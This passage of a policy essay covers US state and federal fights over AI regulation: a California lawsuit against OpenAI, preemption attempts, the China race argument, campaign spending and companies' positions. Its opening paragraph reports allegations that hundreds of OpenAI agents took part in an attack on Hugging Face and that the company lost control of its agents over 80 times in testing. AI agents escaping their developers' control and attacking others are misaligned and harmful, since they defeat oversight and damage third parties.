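California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigators. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court.

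The first page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. So the state, like the Commerce Department in June, used older law when something went wrong. Unlike the department, Bonta published his accusations and has to prove them to a judge.

### The China argument against state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the country in its race with China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and others voted for removal only after a compromise had collapsed. Still, the race argument did not outweigh worries about child safety, artists' rights and the powers of the states, even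 in a Republican-controlled Senate.

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported them, warning that China would catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard. When Congress left preemption out of the defense act, he signed the December 11 order against state AI laws.

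In the order, Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy and said American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also used federal funding to put pressure on states. The order could not repeal state laws, because only Congress or an agency acting under a federal statute can displace them. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal preemption effort since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

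Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the next summer. The pressure may have worked better on Republicans. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill did not become law.

In March 2026 the administration's National Policy Framework recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that the subject crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Safety advocates had hoped to use the same argument to secure federal duties, but the White House used it to justify removing state duties and offered no equivalent federal ones.

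By September the argument had moved on to federal rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and said that companies "can self-police", Roll Call reports. The leading bills did not propose a moratorium, and the closest provision in the FRONTIER Act was a power to suspend a particular model for up to 90 days at a time. Johnson was arguing against the most restrictive kind of rule, and his argument doesn't carry over to requirements for audits or incident reports. Trump went further and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

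### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. The network's leaders said that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win.

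Advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, rather than making the China argument to voters. The network's strategists may have concluded, as the pollsters did, that the China argument persuades politicians and donors more than the public.

Candidates who favor AI rules also have financial backing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce technology lobby facing Illinois legislators, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it.

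### Where the companies stand

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each sent proposals to the White House. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws as part of a plan to stay ahead of China. Google supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, which it treated as a national security issue.

By August 2026 the companies' positions had spread out. The Chinese business outlet Yicai summarized them in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

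| Company | Federal rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One national safety standard, set by Congress | Replace them, after using similar state laws as the model |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, independent assessment, and power to block dangerous models | Keep them unless Congress passes something as strong |
| Google | An industry-backed body under federal oversight to verify voluntary audits | Not part of the summary |
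| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as supporters of open-weight models | No early restrictions on the models themselves | Not part of the summary |

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said the company plans to encourage California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, then have Congress adopt the result. If that works, a standard developed largely without the China argument could become federal law. It could also keep states from setting stricter rules, because OpenAI wants the federal law to replace the state ones.

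Companies that disagree about nearly every rule can all claim to be protecting the country. The open-weight companies make their own security argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve cybersecurity and speed up innovation.

### What the comparison can bear

The state record doesn't prove that advocates should have left China out of their arguments. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, while Republicans held Congress and the White House in 2025 and 2026. State bills also don't need 60% of a senate to get to a vote. And a state legislator who votes for an AI law is unlikely to take the blame for losing a military contest with China.

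California, New York and Illinois stand out because their bills passed. Testing the effect of the China argument would also require looking at the state bills that failed, including Utah's, and how their sponsors defended them.

Party control doesn't fully explain why these laws passed, though. Illinois's House voted 110 to 0 for a bill that set binding rules for frontier developers and required yearly audits. Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it, about six months after a Republican president had attacked such laws as helping the country's rivals. Those Republicans did not have to answer to the White House in the way that members of Congress do, but they belonged to the president's party and had heard his argument.

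The state laws show that state legislators can pass binding rules covering loss of control without promising to beat China, even while opponents warn about China. It is less clear whether Congress could do the same. The nearest thing to a test is the FRONTIER Act, which borrows much of SB 53 and whose sponsors barely mention China, but it has not had a committee vote.
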